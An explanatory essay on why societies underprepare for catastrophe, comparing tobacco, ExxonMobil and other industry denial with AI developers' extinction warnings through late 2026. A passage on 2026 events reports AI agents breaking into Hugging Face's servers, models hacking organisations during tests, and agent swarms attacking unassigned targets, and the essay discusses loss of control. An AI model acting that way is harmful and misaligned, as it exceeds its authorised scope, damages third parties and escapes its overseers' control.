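# AI developers who warn of catastrophe: credibility, public attention, political response and continued investment

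## Why societies underprepare for catastrophes

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable AI systems, signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. They have gone on building the technology with more money each year. The tobacco and oil industries, by contrast, disputed the evidence that their products were dangerous, while the public stayed unsure and governments acted late. If that kind of denial is what keeps societies from dealing with large dangers, an industry that announces the danger itself should make a great difference, but it may make little if the causes lie elsewhere.

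Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Developers' warnings are public statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, made by these companies' leaders, staff or recent staff.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not exist yet, but several frontier developers have named it as a goal, and the most serious warnings are about it.

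Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and nobody can correct them or shut them down. It can happen without malice, when a capable system works towards something its makers did not intend. Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, is a separate danger.

### How to tell that a risk is neglected

Catastrophe neglect is the tendency of individuals, markets and governments to spend less on preventing rare, very large disasters than their expected harm would justify. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, proposed a rough way to compare spending with expected harm. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* covers asteroid strikes, particle-accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, and he restated part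 of its argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Let C be what a government spends on averting a disaster, L the loss if it happens and P its probability. If spending equals expected harm, then C = PL, and dividing C by L gives the probability that the spending implies. Posner called this inverse cost-benefit analysis.

Posner's clearest example is asteroids. He wrote that NASA had a budget of more than $10 billion a year and spent $4 million of it on mapping large asteroids that pass dangerously close to Earth. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of Posner's book, goes through his calculation for an asteroid two kilometres across that kills 1.5 billion people. At $2 million a life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion. Spending $4 million a year would match the expected loss only if the probability of such a strike were about 1 in 800 million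 a year. The estimated probability is about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher.

However, that ratio does not show how much to spend. Parson objects that it compares total spending with total loss, when what matters is how much risk the next dollar removes. The right amount to spend on even a terrible danger is zero if no available measure reduces it, and far below the expected harm if a cheap fix removes it entirely. The ratio can therefore reveal gaps of several orders of magnitude, as with asteroids, but is not much use for finer judgments. AI is a harder case than asteroids because experts disagree widely about both P and how much risk additional spending would remove.

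### Who pays and who benefits

The simplest explanation of neglect comes from economists, who point out that protection from a global disaster is a public good. A country that pays for it cannot stop other countries from benefiting without paying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about extinction risks in a 2013 paper, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research centre he directed, concluded that individual nations will tend to underinvest in protection.

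Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and that a $20 billion programme would lower its probability by one percentage point. The programme would avoid $100 billion of expected loss, five times its price. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, one that funded the programme alone would spend $20 billion and receive a tenth of the benefit, $10 billion, leaving it $10 billion worse off. If all ten shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 billion and come out $8 billion ahead. But a country that dropped out while the other nine paid would gain the full $10 billion, so each country has an incentive to leave the funding to the others.

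Free riding is a weaker explanation when one country receives a large share of the benefit. In the same example, a country that received 30% of the benefit would get $30 billion for its $20 billion, so it should buy the whole programme itself, even if others ride free. Large rich countries may often be in that position. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that, on plausible estimates of risk and cost, many of the preventive measures open to governments pass a standard cost-benefit test, without any appeal to the interests of distant generations. If that is right, a rich state that skips such measures is failing by its own ordinary standards, and free riding cannot be the whole explanation. Posner adds that large countries may hold back on purpose, at a cost to themselves, to avoid rewarding free riders.

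The gap between cost and benefit is even wider for a private company. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a product that would earn it $50 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing the same $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to the world is $100 billion, twice the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and the product looks like an excellent investment. Extinction would kill the shareholders too, which should matter to them, but their lives are a tiny share of the total. The calculation is the same even if the company knows the odds exactly and publishes them.

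Insurance normally discourages risk a little, because insurers charge risky firms more. The insurance chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book explains why this effect is unreliable for global catastrophes. Insurers work best with evidence from past losses and legal precedent, and businesses work best when the capital available matches the capital at risk, but global catastrophes meet none of these conditions.

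### Politicians and voters

Posner's other reasons concern politicians and officials. He imagines a tsunami like that of December 2004 striking once a century and killing 250,000 people, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning sirens, evacuation plans and some public education would have cost less than any reasonable estimate of those losses. But an event with a 1% chance each year has just under a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and about a 4% chance within a four-year term, so a politician who ignores the risk will probably have left office before it happens. Officials also have many other things to attend to, and Posner thinks they cope by setting a high threshold for attention and ignoring any risk below it.

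Writers on catastrophe also dismiss some risks as too remote. Parson lists superintelligent machines among the dangers that Posner raised and then quickly dismissed in his 2004 book, on the grounds that they would need decades of scientific advance.

Voters could change politicians' incentives by rewarding those who prepare. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do so. For some 3,100 counties, they collected data on federal spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness (such as flood control and earthquake planning), disaster damage, and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They then checked whether a county that received more money than usual in the three years before an election moved towards the president's party. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the national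 swing in each election, which ruled out explanations based on fixed differences between places, such as coastal counties voting differently from inland ones.

Healy and Malhotra find that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a head was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 a vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over its whole life, after discounting. Over the two decades to 2004, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about sixteen dollars to one. The returns on preparedness are averages, and additional projects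 would presumably yield less, but returns could fall a long way from $15 on the dollar before more spending stopped being worthwhile.

Why voters behave like this is less clear than the study's title suggests. If they cared only about the recent past, spending in the last year before an election should have had a larger effect, and it did not. Projects begun and finished within one term won no votes either, so the explanation is not that a later president gets the credit. Who received the money did seem to matter. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not rule out that voters never hear about preparedness. But if the distinction between private payments and collective benefits is the right one, voters will probably not reward spending on protection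 against extinction, because its benefits are collective.

### Dangers without precedent

The voters Healy and Malhotra studied had disasters to learn from. In 95% of the cases in their data (each case is one county in one election cycle), a natural event had done at least $50,000 of damage in the preceding three years. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) is about rare catastrophes, which give societies no such experience. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each have an incentive to deplete something they share, such as a fishery. Wiener argues that societies can overcome tragedies of the commons when experience teaches them to act together. He attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to political forces and to psychological heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge risks.

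Societies prepare poorly for human extinction in large part because they have no experience of it. People tend to judge a danger by whether they can recall an example, and here there is none. Legislatures usually write safety laws after an accident, using the findings of an inquiry, and courts deter carelessness by making those responsible pay damages afterwards. Neither could respond to an extinction, because no one would be left to hold an inquiry or a trial.

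Still, people do sometimes examine a danger that has never occurred. Around 2000, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States caused controversy because some feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Parson recounts that Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, each commissioned a risk assessment. Both teams reasoned partly from the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. The CERN team put the upper bound on the risk at 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team put it at 1 in 500,000, with alternative assumptions that gave anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, a ten-million-fold spread. The collider started up, and no strangelet appeared. The episode shows that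 public alarm can prompt institutions to assess an unprecedented risk, but that the resulting estimates may settle little and may come from institutions with an interest in going ahead.

### Four predictions

Free riding, limited liability, short terms of office, overloaded officials, voters who don't reward prevention and lack of experience with catastrophe all lead societies to underprepare. These are separate mechanisms from economics, political science and psychology rather than a single theory, so any one of them may not hold even if the others do. Together they suggest that when a new catastrophic risk appears, people will doubt the warnings and pay little attention to the subject, governments will act late, and money will go to the hazard rather than to its prevention.

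Hardly any of these mechanisms involves an industry lying. Industry denial is an industry's organised effort to dispute or play down evidence that its product is dangerous. It can make all four outcomes worse, but some can occur without it.

Of the reasons societies underprepare for catastrophes, doubt depends most on the manufacturer's denial of the danger. When a manufacturer calls its product safe and outside scientists call it deadly, a sensible person who can't check either claim may assume the truth lies somewhere in between. Without the manufacturer's denial, much of that doubt should disappear. Some would remain, because the public would still have no example of the catastrophe to look at, and because people may wonder what a company stands to gain by frightening them.

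It is less clear whether low attention explains underpreparation for AI risk. Overloaded officials and a lack of vivid examples would keep a risk obscure even if its developers were candid, but a famous chief executive's warning makes news, which can draw attention to the risk. Parson, summarising research on how people perceive risk, notes that they tend to ignore small probabilities unless the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, in which case they tend to overestimate it. Superintelligence is arguably all three. The relevant measure is salience, meaning how much attention an issue receives relative to others, rather than agreement, since a person can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity but rarely think about it.

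Honesty from AI developers about the risks would do little to make governments act sooner. Ministers could no longer excuse delay by saying that the companies dispute the evidence. But ministers would still serve short terms, voters would still give little credit for disasters that did not happen, and other countries would still be reluctant to pay. Governments would therefore probably take easier steps first, such as hearings, speeches and voluntary pledges, and pass and enforce binding laws later. It is hard to say how late is too late, because a levee can be judged by whether it was ready before the flood, but nobody knows the corresponding date for AI.

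Investment does not depend on denying the danger. The company with the $50 billion product had no need to deceive anyone, because most of the expected harm fell on other people. A truthful warning could still slow investment if it put off customers or investors, or if a government cited it to tax or restrict the product. Otherwise, investment in the hazard should keep growing alongside the warnings, with spending on prevention far behind. This prediction would be wrong if investment fell after credible warnings, or if developers' spending on safety began to catch up with their spending on more capable systems.

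## How industries usually respond to evidence that their products are dangerous

Companies that deny their product is dangerous usually argue that the evidence is inconclusive rather than try to prove the product safe. This is less risky, because scientists could disprove an outright claim of safety and courts could punish the company for making it. In the best-documented cases, managers learn from their own scientists or lawyers that the evidence against the product is serious. They then pay for research and publicity that make the evidence look unsettled, call for more study, and argue that rules would be premature.

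An industry can save money by delaying a new rule, even if every scientist ends up disagreeing with the industry. If the rule would cost $1 billion a year, a campaign that delays it for two and a half years saves $2.5 billion.

### Tobacco

By the early 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in patients and in experiments on mice. The heads of the largest American cigarette companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because their money could give more prominence to researchers who doubted the link.

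On 4 January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It was meant to reach 43 million Americans, according to the introduction to the text in *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the University of California, San Francisco's tobacco archive. The companies and associations said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that the statistics against cigarettes could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of national repute and advised by a board with no stake in the industry.

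Parts of this were defensible in 1954. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled against the cigarette companies half a century later, accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964. A manufacturer could therefore have honestly called the question open. The companies were at fault because, as Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), they recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 while running a joint campaign to deny it.

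The consensus came with the US Surgeon General's report of January 1964. His committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that its effect "far outweighs all other factors", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The companies had some notice, because the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a large cigarette maker, had summarised the forthcoming report in an internal memo of July 1963, which Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes.

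Scientists were now harder to win over, but the tobacco companies still had smokers to reassure. In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson drafted a plan to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only a guess about who the author was.

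In 1972, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's trade association, told its president that the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. In the memo, which SourceWatch quotes, he described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the public's right to smoke without urging anyone to take it up, and encouraging objective research as the only way to resolve the health question.

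Calling for more research makes a holding strategy hard to attack. Scientists generally want more research, and a company that pays for it looks responsible. But no study answers every question, so a government that agrees to wait for certainty may wait indefinitely. The funding also gives academics a financial tie to the industry. *Inventing conflicts of interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the tobacco campaign depended on creating such ties.

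When officials began to act, the companies could slow them down. Philip Morris had what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy against the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that the strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. Companies also offered governments voluntary agreements, for example on marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a British-based tobacco company as evidence that the companies knew such agreements were ineffective and promoted them to forestall binding rules and keep their access to ministers.

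The industry eventually changed its story. The historian Robert Proctor complained that companies fighting lawsuits now claimed everyone had always known smoking was bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame, according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrective statements in 2006. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* records that appeals and other delays kept these out of newspapers and off television until 2017 and 2018, more than 60 years after the Frank Statement.

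### ExxonMobil

Exxon's scientists made numerical forecasts of global warming, so researchers can measure how much the company knew. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected all the known temperature projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999.) They found 16 projections in 12 documents, seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these projections, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from outside researchers.

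Supran and colleagues then checked whether the temperature rise per decade in each projection matched the measured rise over the same years, within the margin of uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. But a projection can fail this test because its author guessed future emissions wrongly, even if the climate science behind it was good. When the researchers corrected for this by measuring warming against the change in the heat that greenhouse gases trap, 12 of the 16 passed. Counting each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contains, gives pass rates of 75% to 83%.

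Projections by Exxon's scientists averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007. Their median estimate of when human-caused warming would first stand out from natural variation was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

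In public, Exxon's leaders cast doubt on the science. The company's approach, according to a 1988 internal memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty". Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's scientists had projected in 1982 that the higher concentration would cause about 1.3°C of additional warming.

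The company published some of its science. Supran and colleagues examined 72 peer-reviewed publications by its scientists, which any climate researcher could have read. But most voters and politicians don't read scientific journals, and they were far more likely to hear the chief executive.

Nobody in 1982 could check a forecast for 2019, so its later success doesn't show that managers were sure of it at the time. The uncertainty that the company's scientists reported is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how things turned out. They put a margin of about 21% either way on their projected warming, compared with 16% for independent academics, and they never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. Managers who called the whole question open were therefore claiming much more doubt than their own experts had.

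Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and have supported campaigns to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. ExxonMobil and its defenders deny that the company misled people. But the internal documents are in public archives, so readers who distrust the authors can repeat the comparison.

### How common denial is

The sugar industry probably used these methods before tobacco did. American sugar producers set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position, eleven years before the tobacco committee was formed. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the committee then hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. His move suggests that these methods can spread between industries when people who know them change jobs.

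*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compared campaigns to spread doubt by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, a pesticide manufacturer, and a think tank that played down climate change, and listed 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited respected people to their side, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and sought influence over government.

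These cases support the claim that denial is a familiar and often effective choice for a company whose main product turns out to be harmful, but they don't show how often industries behave this way. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their cases because the deception was already well documented, and historians know so much about tobacco because leaks and lawsuits made the industry's files public. A company that found a hazard early and quietly withdrew the product would leave no such record.

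### A forecast for AI companies

In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considered whether AI companies would make the same choice. He distinguished between scepticism meant to improve understanding of superintelligence and "politicised scepticism", which has another purpose, such as protecting profits from regulation. The same argument can serve either purpose, and Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

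At the time, Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, because earlier hype about AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had also expressed scepticism. One commentator suspected Zuckerberg of a business motive, though Baum said this might be conjecture. Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns to promote scepticism. A survey of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities had found only two whose members dismissed the risks. Baum expected the temptation to politicise scepticism to grow if the technology became profitable and regulation threatened the profits.

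Baum thought that a campaign of doubt about AI's dangers could work even better than the tobacco industry's campaign. Outside doctors could study smokers, but many of the people best placed to judge advanced AI are building it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. The uncertainty would also be harder to resolve, because there is no theory of intelligence comparable to the fairly simple physics behind climate projections. Some AI companies also own the search engines and social networks through which the public would follow the argument.

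Baum also suggested that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, as polluters sometimes advertise their care for the environment.

AI companies have since begun to earn large revenues, and the heads of three leading developers have publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, although some other AI companies dismiss it. Denial is therefore less common than the tobacco precedent would suggest. But Baum's reasons for thinking that denial would be persuasive also apply to warnings. If most of the expertise is inside the companies, their warnings deserve attention, but the public is poorly placed to check whether they are true.

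### People who warned about their own work

There are older cases in which people warned about a technology they were developing or selling. They turned out very differently.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, sent a secret report to the War Department. It became known as the Franck Report, after the physicist James Franck, who chaired their committee. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place in front of international observers. They risked influence and standing more than money, because they had no product to sell, and secrecy rules kept them from appealing to the public. The report changed very little. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could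 propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima that August. The arms race they had predicted in the report did follow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Biologists had more success in the 1970s, partly because they paused their own work first. Recombinant DNA techniques allowed researchers to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared this could produce bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The signatories risked losing time in a very competitive field and inviting regulation of their own research. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under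 precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that bound the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

Pausing was relatively easy for Berg's generation of scientists. There was hardly any industry yet (Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976), and a public funder could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

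In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, questioned the science and opposed regulation for years, while promising to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. In 1986, the year after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, the company endorsed international limits, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DuPont still kept producing CFCs. It announced a phase-out only in March 1988, within two weeks of a NASA-led panel's report that strengthened the case against them. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996.

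DuPont's change of position shows that a large manufacturer can come to support regulation, but the conditions made it fairly easy. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, it was well placed to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors as well.

### What is different about AI

AI developers' warnings resemble each of these cases in some ways, but they came unusually early for an industry with a product to sell. DuPont resisted for twelve years after the first scientific warning, and the ozone hole was already visible when it changed its position. The AI executives signed their statement on extinction without a record of harm forcing them to, while experts still disagreed widely about the probability of such a catastrophe. But without that record, outsiders also have no equivalent of cancer rates or temperature records to test the warning against. Calls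 for more research are therefore more reasonable here than they were for tobacco in 1972, which makes it harder to tell an honest call from a holding strategy.

AI chief executives who warn of catastrophe also have more power over the technology than Franck or Berg had. Franck and his colleagues could not stop the bomb, and Berg could only ask other laboratories to follow his example. Sitting chief executives have a large say in what their companies build, though investors and parent companies limit it. Tobacco and oil executives with similar authority mostly disputed the danger of their products until long after the science was clear.

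Yet the AI companies have kept developing and selling more capable systems, without a lasting halt. The biologists paused their experiments before agreeing on any rules, and DuPont eventually stopped making CFCs. Either course would be more expensive for the AI companies, because advanced AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's, and no treaty holds their competitors to the same limits.

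AI developers' private views are also harder to predict. Supran and colleagues could show that ExxonMobil misled people because its scientists' forecasts were more alarming than its chief executives' speeches. An AI company's leaders might privately be more worried than they sound, or less, so anyone who obtained its internal documents would have to check for both.

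## What AI developers have said about catastrophe, and which companies disagree

AI executives' public statements about catastrophe date from before OpenAI was founded, and they vary more than headlines about "AI leaders" suggest. Saying that AI could kill everyone commits a speaker to very little compared with putting a number on the danger, saying that it may arrive within a year, or asking for a law that would let a government stop the work.

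Who is speaking also matters. An executive can change what the company builds. A company can face lawsuits over what it leaves out when it writes to its shareholders. Current employees have seen the newest systems but could lose their jobs. People who have resigned can speak more freely, but they know less about the current work each month.

### The early warnings

In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said in public that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes both remarks in a late 2024 post in The Obsolete Newsletter, and says Altman is sometimes glib on the subject. The June remark does sound like a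 joke. The blog post was serious, but Altman was ranking threats in it, and he could have ranked this one first while still thinking it was small.

The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did several of their senior colleagues and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists.

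The statement could attract this many names because it was a single sentence with no probability, no date and no request to any company. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign, and a developer could sign without changing its plans.

OpenAI was more specific that July, when it announced a new safety team and wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI" (quoted by Lovely). This was an official company statement about the state of its science, and other researchers could dispute it by producing a solution.

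### A softer tone

The warnings then became milder. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, did not mention extinction, and the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

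Lovely thinks the main cause was pressure on growing companies from investors, lawyers and above all the prospect of regulation, though he allows that the two men may have changed their minds. The quotations do not show which explanation is right. Altman's remark of November 2023 is compatible with the statement he signed in May, because a 10% risk of extinction would deserve to be a global priority and would still leave survival very likely. But the public did hear about the danger less often from the people best known for raising it.

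In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had previously wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for" and now meant to set out the risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his complaint that the alarm of 2023 and 2024 often came in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thought the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was also a mistake, since "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

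### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Also in July, current employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of other organisations in a letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, they wrote that there might be only months left to strengthen defences.

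ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly in early September that the threat to humanity's existence was getting too little attention. On 12 September, their former chief executive published an essay that took up the phrase from the employees' letter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that he believed AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly able to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet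 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

This forecast, the most precise and urgent in the executives' record, is about damage to property. Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful, but he put no date on anything close to extinction. Hassabis was similarly cautious at a summit in Dublin in October. Rai reports that he called the recent attacks early warning shots and said that major incidents could follow as early as 2027. The public can check the executives' warnings of large, recoverable disasters fairly soon because those warnings have dates, but it may never be able to check their undated warnings about the end of humanity.

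Amodei proposed that every frontier developer should give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that developers in democracies should agree on common standards and limits, and that governments should seek agreement with authoritarian states. He added that pacing development did not mean halting it. Altman agreed, writing on X that development should not stop but "should be slower than it otherwise could be." Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that AI might act in ways people could not understand or interrupt, and that one company, country or person might use it to dominate everyone else.

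### Two essays on one day

Both men went further on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei published first, two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones. He also wanted the government to be able to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily.

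A power to halt one dangerous model is very different from a general pause, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

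Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Most safety research aims at alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Amodei's case for carrying on rests on developers doing this work well, but Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up that control.

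Their remedy was weaker than Amodei's because they wanted developers to agree on standards among themselves and did not propose a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists what they left open, including where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some kinds of improvement. If outsiders could not measure progress, they would have to trust each company's account of whether it had kept to the limit.

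Some independent writers thought the executives were still too relaxed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. He favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported much of the proposed legislation but complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make AI safe. He added that Amodei has to take this position because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it.

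### What the probabilities refer to

Few executives have estimated the probability of catastrophe. In 2023 Amodei said on a podcast that he saw a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation, including through misuse and wars brought on by AI as well as loss of control. At a conference in September 2025 he said 25%. Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, spoke earlier that year of a 20% chance of annihilation. Hassabis has declined to give a figure, saying only that the risk is not zero. Some former employees give higher estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

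Averaging such figures is misleading because they are answers to different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety research on language models at OpenAI, published several estimates, including three that could each truthfully be reported as his "probability of doom". He gave a 22% probability to AI taking over, 20% to most people dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in the same period.

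A catastrophe can also be defined as something far short of extinction. For a study published in July 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. The researchers counted more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Rai reports that the experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks over five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Amodei's botnet could count as a catastrophe by this definition without killing anyone.

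Estimates of the risk also depend on how likely people think it is that companies will build superintelligence by today's methods. Suppose two people agree that, if companies do, there is a 20% chance that it would end humanity. The first expects companies to build it that way and says 20%. The second thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will, and says 10%. They agree about how dangerous the technology is, and the average of their answers, 15%, represents neither person's view.

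Amodei now objects to the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it "very small". This needn't contradict his earlier 25% estimate, which may have reflected how well he expected people to choose. But his estimates are hard to interpret without knowing which choices he assumed. Forecasting this risk is particularly difficult for executives because they are partly predicting their own behaviour.

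### The executives who disagree

The leaders of several companies that supply, fund or compete with the frontier developers have been much less worried. Lovely collected statements by the heads of the largest technology companies up to late 2024 and found that Musk was the only one then in office who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it.

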